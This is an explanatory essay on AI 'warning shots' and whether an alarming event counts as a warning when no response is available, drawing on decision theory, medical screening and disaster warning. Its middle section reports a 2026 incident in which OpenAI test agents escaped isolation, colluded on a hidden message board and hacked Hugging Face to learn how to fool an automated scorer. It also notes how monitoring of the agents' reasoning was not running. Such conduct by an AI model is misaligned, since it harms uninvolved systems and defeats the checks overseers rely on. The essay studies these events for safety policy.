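# Does an AI warning count as a warning if no response is available?

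## What people mean by an AI warning shot

An AI warning shot is an alarming event, caused by an AI system and short of catastrophe, that points to a larger danger to come. The phrase is common among people who study existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced systems cause human extinction or something about as bad. People who use it usually expect that a frightening but survivable event will happen first, and that governments and companies will then do what they have put off. Whether that expectation is sound depends partly on politics. It also depends on the conceptual question of whether an alarming event counts as a warning when nobody who learns of it can do anything about the danger.

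### From the sea to AI

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a warship could lawfully stop merchant ships in wartime and examine their papers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare* describes the standard procedure. The warship first hailed the merchant ship and ordered it to stop for boarding. If the ship ignored the hail, the warship fired a shot across its bow. If it still sailed on, the warship's captain could use force, including firing into the ship, but he had to raise his true flag first. Firing into a merchant ship without warning breached international norms. Armies and police forces also fire deliberately harmless shots to make someone halt or withdraw. Martin, in *A shot across the bows*, dates the looser sense of the phrase, a warning of any kind, to the twentieth century.

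The naval warning shot was meant for the master of a merchant ship, who had heard the demand, knew how to meet it and still had time to stop. The shot only showed him that the naval captain was serious. Nobody aims an AI event and no demand precedes it, so the people who hear of it must work out for themselves what danger it points to and what stopping would involve.

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. The broadest use covers any AI-caused event that raises concern, whatever damage it does. The site's example is an AI system of human-level intelligence that tries to take over a data centre and fails before doing much harm. A narrower use adds that the event may lead to strong measures against the risk. The page's opening definition mentions only increased concern,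 but its summary also includes the measures. The difference matters because people can be very concerned about a danger for which no measures exist.

Other writers narrow the term by the amount of harm. On the EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a topic page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, only a global catastrophe counts, and only if it lowers existential risk by making people worry about later catastrophes. Lesser events are "warning signs", and a "fire alarm" is a warning sign that makes the danger common knowledge, so that each person knows that everyone else has seen it too. According to the page, though, people use the three terms interchangeably. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the same forum, defines the term much more broadly, as a "non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers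 did not intend. An AI system's failed attempt to seize a data centre would meet that definition but fall far short of the topic page's.

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, raises a problem that applies to all of these definitions. Gwern was writing about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for threatening users, though it could not carry out its threats. Some people saw an early sign of hostile machine behaviour, and others saw a funny bug that Microsoft would soon patch. Gwern concluded that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can interpret the event either way. A sceptic who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised only to do so after an event that he finds convincing. Near misses can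 even make people less cautious. Gwern notes that inquiries into industrial accidents regularly find earlier signs that staff had discounted because nothing bad followed.

The charge of circularity is strongest against definitions that mention concern, because concern is an effect on the audience. It is weaker against definitions based on what the event is evidence of. A hairline crack in an aircraft wing is evidence of metal fatigue whether or not the mechanic notices it, and an AI event can likewise be evidence of a larger danger. But as Gwern points out, somebody has to draw the conclusion, and the people best placed to draw it often have reasons not to.

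### Why people wait for one

The earliest arguments about AI risk left little room for warning shots, because they held that things would go from apparently fine to lost so quickly that all useful work had to come beforehand. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the first writers on the subject, and argues that the way companies now build AI has weakened it. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model with its own aims might act on them early and clumsily, before its developers change it. A model that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others may also overestimate its abilities and fail in public.

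According to the post, such failures matter mainly for political reasons. Legislators find it hard to justify rules against a harm that has never happened, and after an incident they no longer have to act on a forecast alone. In a statement reproduced in the post, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that much more significant action "will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He also wanted enough detail about the danger to write rules with a chance of reducing it. An alarming event can provide plenty of evidence of danger without providing that detail.

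The usual precedent is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down. The accident changed how Americans saw nuclear risk. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some AI security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act.

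Some people who use the term doubt that a warning shot would lead to effective action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, separates the chance that a warning shot occurs from the chance that it succeeds, meaning that it leads to such action. The post considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that policymakers should not wait for one. It cites COVID-19 as a cautionary case because the pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths but led to surprisingly little preparation for the next one. AISafety.info gives the same pandemic as an example of a warning shot about biological risk. The two descriptions are compatible only if a warning that fails completely still counts as a warning.

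### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have to see the models' full ability. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that did most of the damage.

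Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was or which model it used, and had reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. By July 20, about a week after the break-in, its staff had connected that activity to Hugging Face, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

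On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller account in a technical report with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers published their own account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, took no payment from the company, and looked mainly at the week of July 7 to 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they wrote. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, made contact through an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of the agents went on to take part in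 the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few declined, and some of those left messages objecting.

The agents' motive took longer to establish. OpenAI's statement of July 21 described models so fixed on solving a test that they went to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of making contact. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had reached those answers by the intended route, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and that these made up 93 per cent of the problems under discussion on the board.

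The correction changes what the incident is evidence of. A model stealing answers is evidence of cheating and of a security problem at its developer. Hundreds of agents working together to deceive whatever checks their work is a worse sign, since developers rely on those checks to find out whether a model is safe. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running page it updated in September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had at first treated the incident primarily as a security issue and had since come to see misaligned behaviour as the driver. Gwern's remark fits here rather well, since the break-in was a fact by July 16 but the company took some weeks to conclude that it was a warning about misalignment.

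There had been earlier signs. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts that on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, responders traced it to agents on the board, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, inadvertently wiping the board, and the tests resumed. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the board or understand what it meant. By July 8 the agents had a new one. Two employees had also warned top executives months before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The executives told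 them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the model releases on schedule.

OpenAI conceded in August that it should have responded sooner to some of these signals. It also estimated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the tools available in July would have worked, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. Even so, the people who saw the signs in May and June were in something like the merchant captain's position, because they could have stopped the tests.

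The incident did real but limited damage. According to Axios's summary of the technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and got into a few accounts on other services, though OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, observed that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The incident easily fits the broad use of "warning shot", but it falls far below the EA Forum's threshold of a global catastrophe and is a little too harmful for Gwern, who would call a shot that hits someone simply a shot.

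Many people called the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident a warning shot. Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly at the British government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that he considered it "a clear warning shot", after years in which people had dismissed misalignment as science fiction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call about loss of control. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also urged readers to see it as a warning shot, because in no earlier publicly known case had AI models chosen an uninvolved target and attacked it from start to finish against their developer's intentions. OpenAI first described an "unprecedented cyber incident", but by August it was calling it a warning shot "for us and for the world". Anthropic and Meta had meanwhile disclosed that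 their models had also hacked real systems during testing, which makes it hard to attribute the problem to one careless laboratory.

Some experts did attribute it to roughly that. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that a test environment with any connection to an outside service was never properly sealed. On their account, the incident calls for better engineering of a fairly familiar kind. Others took the same break-in as an argument about openness. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw it as proof that defenders need unrestricted open models, while Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models.

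Some responses were available in July 2026. Hugging Face shut the agents out and rebuilt the machines they had reached, and OpenAI began stopping the tests after its alert went off. Those steps dealt with one incident, but Wallich, Hobbhahn and eventually OpenAI took it as a sign that more capable agents at any company could do the same thing where more is at stake. An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Booth, said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and that its staff patch each escape but cannot patch everything a creative AI might try. No law had required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. A merchant captain who heard the gun knew that he had to stop, and he was able to. What would have had to be available, and to whom, for the Hugging Face incident to count as a warning?

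## The criterion and the argument for it

The merchant captain knew what to do and had time to do it. He also had a crew who could stop the ship, nothing forbade him to stop, and stopping was cheaper than a cannonball through the hull. The criterion for AI warnings has the same five parts. An event is a warning for an actor about a danger only if the actor has at least one response that meets all of these conditions:

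1. The actor knows of the response.
2. It is feasible, meaning that the actor has the skill, money and equipment to carry it out.
3. It is permitted, both by the law and by anyone else who can overrule the actor.
4. It is quick enough to work within the lead time, the interval between the warning and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more.
5. It is worth its cost, given how much harm it would probably prevent.

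A response is any action that would lower the danger the event points to, so it can be a law or a boycott as well as a change to the software. The first four conditions make up actionability. The fifth concerns whether an action the actor could take would also be sensible.

The words "only if" mean that a response is necessary but not sufficient, since the event must also be evidence of the danger. A single response has to meet all five conditions. Suppose a company could shut a model down today but has no right to, and has the right to retrain it but would need two years when it has only six months. The company can use neither response, because each fails at least one condition.

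The nearest published equivalent is a scheme for rating what governments could do in an AI crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a library of nearly 30 crisis scenarios and asked three yes-or-no questions about each government capability. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government field it in time without special preparation? Would the whole response fail without it? They also scored effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The second question covers feasibility and speed, and the two scales cover cost. No question covers permission, though they list legal powers among the things a state should settle before a crisis. They also note that existing databases of AI incidents sort failures by cause and harm, not by remedy, so someone who looks up an incident probably won't learn whether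 anyone could have done something about it.

### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose a small change to training would stop AI agents from deceiving the software that checks their work, and any developer could make the change in an afternoon. If nobody has thought of it, only the first condition fails. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, similarly requires that somebody has imagined the catastrophe and told it as a story with at least one "pivotal node", a point at which someone could act and change the ending. In the paper's bioweapon example, a flagged query leads security agencies to search known laboratories for the materials and to consider warning subway passengers. If the agencies had never thought the story through, the same query would give them little idea where to look.

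The first condition is harder to meet when the response has to be more specific. Dario Amodei wants enough detail to write rules, which is a demanding standard. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an EA Forum post by the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, sets a much easier one. It recommends teaching people in advance that when an AI system does something alarming, its developers should pause the activity until someone has investigated. People can know of that response without knowing what went wrong.

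Feasibility fails when the actor knows what to do but lacks the means. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may later discover that the model is dangerous. Withdrawing it would be lawful and, if it worked, quick and cheap. But the developer cannot reach the copies that strangers have on their own machines.

Permission is more complicated because it often varies between actors. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 on a range of possible incidents. Both laws mostly require a developer to report only after harm has occurred. If a model's weights leak, for example, SB 53 counts the leak as a critical safety incident only once someone has been killed or injured, or property has been damaged. The developer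 may never see such harm, because it happens on other people's systems. An official who can act only on a reportable incident has to wait, even with a good response plan ready. The developer can act sooner, because the rules only determine when it must report. Gomez and colleagues would let officials escalate before any harm occurs when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see both the risk developing and the resulting harm.

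Ecologists have studied responses that fail only because they are slow. Some ecosystems flip abruptly from one state to another, and certain indicators can signal the flip in advance. In 2009 Biggs, Carpenter and Brock examined whether managers who saw these indicators could still avert it. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) reports that they often could not, and that it was usually too late once the harm was visible. Their chances depended greatly on the cause. Environmental Research Web (2009) reported that managers would have to begin restoring habitat at least 45 years before a flip caused by shoreline building. Biggs concluded that the existing indicators might be useful only where people can change the cause rapidly. Where the cause is slow to change, managers know the remedy and are free to use it, but the warning comes decades too late.

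Finally, an actor may have a response that meets the first four conditions and still be right not to take it. A government might be able to close every large data centre on its territory, but doing so would be absurd if its only evidence of danger were one chatbot that had threatened its users. The fifth condition, that the response be worth taking, differs from the others because it depends on how likely the danger is, and the event itself changes that likelihood. A response that is far too drastic when disaster has a probability of 1 per cent can be well worth taking at 50 per cent.

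### Whose response, and to which danger

Two people can agree on every fact about an event and still disagree about whether a response was available if they have different actors in mind. During the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face could defend its own machines, but it had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI could stop the tests, and could have done so in June. A legislator who read about the incident in the newspaper could at most start drafting a bill.

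They may also have different dangers in mind. If the incident was a warning about leaky test environments, engineers had a fairly good idea of what to do. If it was a warning about agents that band together to deceive, it is much less clear that anyone did. This matters because people may respond to the wrong danger. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might reply that the real risk had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that governments should let them hurry ahead with a better AI for defence against pandemics. That would be a response to bioterrorism, but it could be worse than doing nothing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

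Whether a response is available also depends on timing. Mengesha and colleagues divided each of their scenarios into a series of moments and identified the earliest at which a capability would be useful. By then the need must have arisen, a well-meaning government must be able to tell that it should act, and the action must still be able to reach its target. Acting early usually works better but leaves less time to organise. In most cases they judged that a government could not improvise the capability in time. They put the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control over AI and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. These figures are very tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and supplied the ratings itself. If the general picture is right, the same event could meet the criterion for a government that had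 prepared a year earlier but not for a neighbour that had not.

### Three versions of the claim

On the strict version of the criterion used so far, an event is not a warning if no response is available. On a graded version, an event is more of a warning the more the available responses would achieve. On the separate-question view, an event is a warning if it is good evidence of a danger, whether or not anyone can respond.

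Ordinary language does not settle the matter, but it supports the strict version less than one might expect. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle observed that the verb "warn" has two uses. "I warn you to stay away from my wife" tells the hearer to do something. "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" tells him a fact that bears on his interests. Searle adds that a warning can do both but need not. The strict version fits the first use, since there is no point in telling someone to do what he cannot do. An AI event, however, has no speaker and gives no instructions. If it warns anyone, it does so as a charging bull does, by being a sign of what is coming.

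People who write about AI warning shots also tend to use the term without asking whether a response is available. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 post, includes the Hugging Face incident among "less harmful warning shots" simply because it drew attention to the problem.

The LessWrong post from 2026 that doubts whether any warning shot will lead to effective action is a more deliberate case. It has eight criteria for a successful one:

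- The event is likely to occur.
- It is timely, which means that it comes before the window for an effective preventive response closes.
- It is visceral enough to make an impression.
- It is sudden, so that people do not get used to it by degrees.
- It is unexpected, and so gives its audience a reason to revise their beliefs.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
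- It causes a backlash against AI development, and not a demand for more AI.
- A response is available, in the form of a well-developed and legitimate policy with advocates in good positions.

The post then grades each kind of event it considers as pass, uncertain or fail on these criteria. It leaves out response availability, on the ground that this has little to do with the properties of any particular event. This is close to the separate-question view. The lack of a policy can stop a warning shot from succeeding, but the event is still a warning shot.

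The omission is reasonable for the response discussed in the post, a halt to the development of more capable general AI, because governments are about as ready to impose a halt after a pandemic as after a cyberattack. It is harder to defend for other responses. Vaccine stockpiles would help against an AI-made pathogen but not a water company whose control systems have failed, so the availability of these responses depends on the event. The second criterion also depends on the response, because judging whether an event is timely requires some idea of how long the response would take.

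An imaginary case shows the differences between the three versions more clearly. Suppose an AI agent copies itself out of its developer's test environment in March, and engineers catch it within the hour. Nobody has any useful response until autumn, when researchers discover a change to training that removes the cause of the behaviour. The following March, another agent at the same company does the same thing, and the two sets of logs match line for line.

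On the strict version, the second escape is a warning and the first is not, although the engineers on duty saw the same thing on both days. A defender can reply that an event is a warning only relative to a time, so the first escape became a warning in the autumn, when the discovery gave people something to do about it. This is consistent, but it means that work in a different building can turn an event into a warning six months after it happened. The graded version puts the first escape at zero and the second high on the scale. On the separate-question view, both escapes were equally good warnings of the same danger, and the autumn discovery changed only the world's ability to deal with it.

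The separate-question view seems the most natural description. The cracked aircraft wing is still a sign of metal fatigue when the airline has run out of spare parts. The graded version also has the drawback of combining the strength of the evidence and the availability of a response in one score. A vague hint of a disaster that a cheap precaution would prevent might then score higher than conclusive proof of one that nobody can prevent, which would score zero. A partial response may also achieve nothing. In the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues examined, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were needed at once, so a government with most of them might still have no effective response.

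But the strict version preserves a distinction that the others can obscure. People who expect warning shots to prevent disaster are counting on events like the second escape. If "warning" also covers events like the first, even a confident prediction that there will be warnings provides no reassurance. The main argument for the criterion starts from this point about what warnings are good for.

### What a signal is worth

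In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how much a construction company bidding for a contract should pay a spy to find out the lowest competing bid. The contract goes to the lowest bidder, so with that knowledge the company can bid just under its rival, or stay out if the rival's price would not cover its own expected costs. The information is worth the company's expected profit with it minus its expected profit without it. If the company has already submitted its bid and cannot change it, it should pay nothing for the spy's report, even though the report is just as accurate.

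The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. As Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents it, a person chooses among several acts and can first look at the result of a free experiment. The value of looking is

Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) − maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ)

where the eₖ are the possible results, the Aⱼ are the acts, and EU is expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the first term the person sees the result and then picks the best act for it. In the second he has to pick one act for all results. The first can never be smaller than the second, and it is larger if there is any chance that the result will lead him to choose differently. Skyrms found the basic idea in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

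When a person has only one possible act, the two terms are always equal, so the evidence has no value to him as a guide to action, however strong it is and however alarming the event. Doctors use similar reasoning when they hesitate to screen healthy people for a disease they cannot treat. A defender of the strict version adds the premise that a warning is by its nature useful to the person warned, and concludes that there is no warning where no response is available.

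### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, and there is a 10 per cent probability that the danger is real. An alarming event occurs in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and the event occurs in 80 of the dangerous cases and 90 of the safe ones. When the event occurs, the probability of danger is therefore 80 out of 170, or about 47 per cent.

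Halting development costs 20 and cuts the expected loss from the danger by 90 per cent. Before any signal, carrying on has an expected loss of 10 and halting has one of 21 (the cost of 20 plus a remaining expected loss of 1), so the actor carries on. After the signal, the expected loss is 47.1 from carrying on and 24.7 from halting, so halting saves 22.4. Since the signal appears only 17 per cent of the time, its value beforehand is 17 per cent of that saving, or 3.8. If it does not appear, the probability of danger drops to about 2 per cent and the actor carries on.

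The result depends heavily on how well halting works:

| Share of the danger that halting removes | Expected loss after the signal, carrying on | Expected loss after the signal, halting | Value of the signal beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.1 | 24.7 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 47.1 | 43.5 | 0.6 |
| 42.5% | 47.1 | 47.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 47.1 | 57.6 | 0 |

If halting removes less than about 42.5 per cent of the danger, the signal has no value, because the actor would carry on whether or not it appeared. A halt that removed 40 per cent could be known, feasible, permitted and quick, and still fail the fifth condition. If the loss from halting were 10 instead of 20, the cut-off would fall to about 21 per cent. Reducing that loss can therefore make a worthless signal useful without any change in the evidence. Above the cut-off, the signal's value rises steadily with the effectiveness of the response,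 which fits the graded version rather better than the strict one. On the strict version, a halt that removes 50 per cent of the danger and one that removes 90 per cent count equally.

The example assumes the actor is indifferent to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually measure the value of information by expected monetary benefit in such settings, and have other measures for when attitudes to risk matter. Someone who is especially averse to ruin should enter a number larger than 100 for the catastrophe. Fairly weak responses would then be enough to give the signal some value.

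Good's theorem also rests on assumptions that real AI incidents can violate. It assumes that the experiment does no harm, whereas a warning shot may do serious damage. That is a reason not to hope for a warning shot, but it does not affect what people should do once one has happened. The theorem also assumes that the experiment does not change which acts are available. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. He learns that it was dry but can no longer use it. An AI-caused pandemic could have a similar effect if it left governments too busy with the emergency to regulate AI while companies went on developing it.

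The third assumption is that the person will choose the best act given the evidence, and knows this in advance. Skyrms mentions a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the experiment and then picks the worst act. An organisation may fail to act on the evidence for more ordinary reasons, such as keeping to a release schedule. A company that was never going to use its response gets no benefit from the signal, even if the response meets all five conditions.

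### When the response is to look for one

The actor in the example could only halt or carry on. Suppose now that the actor knows of no response but can spend 5 to search for one. The search has a 30 per cent chance of finding a response in time that, like the first, costs 20 and removes 90 per cent of the danger.

After the signal, that response would save 22.4. A 30 per cent chance of finding it is worth 6.7, and the search costs 5, so searching has a net value of about 1.7. The signal has a 17 per cent chance of appearing, so it is worth about 0.3 beforehand, less than a tenth of its value to an actor who already has the response.

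Without the signal, the search would be a waste of money. At a 10 per cent probability of danger, the actor would not use the response even if he had it. Searching early to have the response ready in case the signal appears is not worthwhile either, because even a search certain to succeed would cost 5, and having the response ready is worth only 3.8. The signal therefore changes what the actor should do even though nobody yet knows how to fix the problem, which meets the requirement of the value-of-information argument.

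On the same figures, the probability of danger after the first of the two identical escapes is 47 per cent, and the developer has good reason to pay for a search. If the search succeeds in the autumn, the developer should adopt the response at once, because with these costs it is worth adopting whenever the probability exceeds about 22 per cent. The second escape need not happen for the developer to act, and it adds no new reason if it does. On the strict version, at least if a response has to be a known fix, the first escape was not a warning when it occurred, even though it gave the developer reason to search for the response and then adopt it.

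An event can also make the search more likely to succeed. A commenter on the post about warning shots as cavalry argued that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study and, with luck, reproduce, much as air accident investigators learn from a crash. In the example, a search with a 10 per cent chance of success would not be worth 5 even after the signal, but it would be if the incident's logs raised that chance to 30 per cent.

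The same calculation applies to preparation. If a measure raised the search's chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, it would be worth up to about 1.1 before any signal had appeared. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding beforehand how to respond, partly because people who have just had a fright, or who have money at stake, may decide badly. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check their contacts with AI companies and with regulators in allied countries. Both measures are cheap, though neither would fix a problem by itself.

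A defender of the strict version can accept all this by counting a search as a response. This is reasonable because a search that might succeed lowers the expected harm, and in the example it meets all five conditions. But the argument then supports only the claim that an event is useless as a warning to an actor who has no useful action left, not even searching or preparing, so it doesn't follow that there was no warning just because nobody knows a fix.

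Even this weaker claim concerns usefulness, which is a poor guide to what counts as a warning. An actor might put the probability of danger at 30 per cent from the start and have the response that removes 90 per cent of it. Carrying on would have an expected loss of 30 and halting one of 23, so he halts before the signal appears and goes on halting when it does. All five conditions hold and the signal has not changed his decision, but it would be odd to say that it was no warning to him. Someone who takes the separate-question view can accept every number in the example and add only that some warnings are useless to the people who receive them.

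How often that happens depends largely on lead time. With the figures above, a search is worth making only if it has at least a 22 per cent chance of succeeding in time. Almost no search will meet that standard if the harm is a day away, so an actor with nothing else to try gains nothing from the signal. An actor with five years' notice may have a great deal to do, even without a known fix.

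## How medicine, disaster warning and intelligence treat warnings without a response

Tests can find some diseases years before the patient feels ill, so doctors have had to decide whether to offer a test when they could do nothing about the result. Disaster planners and intelligence analysts have faced much the same problem with cyclones and armies. People in all three fields usually think a good warning system needs a response, but even when nobody can act on a true sign of danger, they rarely deny that it is a sign.

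### Screening for diseases that doctors cannot treat

Screening means testing apparently healthy people for a disease they do not know they have. In a monograph that the World Health Organization published in 1968, Wilson and Jungner proposed ten principles for deciding when to do it:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Patients can get both the diagnosis and the treatment.
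4. The disease has a latent or early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops from its latent stage.
8. They agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is reasonable in relation to medical spending as a whole.
10. The search for cases continues over time and is not a single campaign.

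They thought the ability to treat the disease was perhaps the most important of these. If treatment works no better when it starts early, the patient gains nothing from an early diagnosis, and alerting him may do harm. They were particularly worried about borderline results, and saw no case for alerting people in that range until trials had shown that treatment helped them.

The list resembles the five conditions for an available response. An accepted treatment is a response the doctor knows of, facilities make it feasible, a latent stage gives it time to work, and the principle about cost covers whether it is worth it. Only permission has no close counterpart. But Wilson and Jungner were deciding whether to screen for a disease, not what a positive test means. They supported screening for phenylketonuria, a very rare inherited condition, because its consequences are severe unless treatment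 starts very early in life. They doubted mass screening for lung cancer because, in at least one survey, patients whose tumours were found early by X-ray did little if any better than those who came in with symptoms. They never suggested that an early tumour was therefore not a sign of worse to come. Much later, trials found that low-dose CT scans reduce deaths among heavy smokers, which strengthened the case for screening.

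Wilson and Jungner also worried about responding too soon. If doctors began to treat mildly raised blood pressure routinely, withholding the drugs from half the patients in a trial would come to seem unethical, and nobody would find out whether the drugs helped. Something similar could happen if every AI company adopted a safety measure after a scare, before anyone had tested it.

### Huntington's disease

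Huntington's disease seems to be a counterexample to the requirement that a treatment exist. It is a fatal inherited disorder that gradually destroys control of movement, thinking and mood, usually from middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting the faulty gene. Researchers identified the gene in 1993, and a blood test can show who carries it. People with a clearly positive result will almost certainly fall ill if they live long enough, and there is no cure.

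Most people at risk decline the test. Some of those who take it use the result to decide whether to have children, or whether to use IVF with embryo testing to avoid passing on the gene. They also use it to plan work, savings and future care, and to decide whether to take part in research. Others have no particular plan but find the uncertainty harder to live with than a bad answer.

The strict version can accommodate most of this. Embryo testing removes the danger to the next generation, and early planning reduces some of the hardship the disease causes, so the result is a warning about those harms. The person who only wants to know is a harder case, because the value-of-information argument assigns no value to a result that changes no decision. One could call his result a prognosis and reserve the word "warning" for the result of his sister, who is planning a family. That usage is defensible,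 but it gives two names to the same laboratory finding.

The conflict between Huntington's testing and Wilson and Jungner's principles is also smaller than it first appears, because the principles restrain a health service that approaches people who have not asked to be tested. People who take the Huntington's test have asked for it, normally after counselling. Clinics generally refuse to test healthy children, who cannot yet make that choice and for whom no treatment would follow. Nobody had a comparable choice about the Hugging Face incident, but AI developers have one when they test their models for dangerous behaviour. They could borrow the principle about agreeing on whom to treat by deciding, before they run a test, how they would respond to a bad result.

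### A warning system in four parts

Disaster planners treat the response as part of a warning system. *Early warning system*, the official definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes a system that enables people to act in time to reduce the risk from a coming hazard. Such a system may have four parts: studying the risks in advance, monitoring and forecasting the hazard, sending out warnings from an official source, and making sure everyone concerned is prepared to respond.

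The wording of the definition is slight evidence against the strict version. The definition requires warnings to be "authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable", and "actionable" would be redundant if nothing else counted as a warning. Its fourth part is preparedness to respond to warnings already received, so the drafters evidently accepted that a warning can reach people who are unprepared for it. They were probably not thinking about this question, though, so the wording should not carry much weight.

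In the UN's programme to extend early-warning systems to every country, the World Meteorological Organization leads on forecasting and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies on preparedness, according to UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*. People can therefore die even when the forecasters do their job perfectly. The United Nations' *Early Warnings for All* page quotes the secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that disaster mortality is at least six times lower in countries with good early-warning systems. Some of that difference must come from other things, such as the sturdier houses and better hospitals these countries also tend to have. He also said that 24 hours' notice can cut the damage by up to 30 per cent, which is only possible where people can do something useful in that time.

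The Colombian town of Armero had a forecast but no effective response. The volcano Nevado del Ruiz had been restless for about a year when it erupted on the night of November 13, 1985. A map that scientists had produced in October showed Armero in the path of possible mudflows. The eruption melted part of the summit ice, and the resulting mudflow took more than two hours to reach the town, where it killed about 20,000 people. Higher ground was within walking distance. The authorities had been reluctant to bear the cost of evacuating people for what might be a false alarm, and nobody organised an effective evacuation that night.

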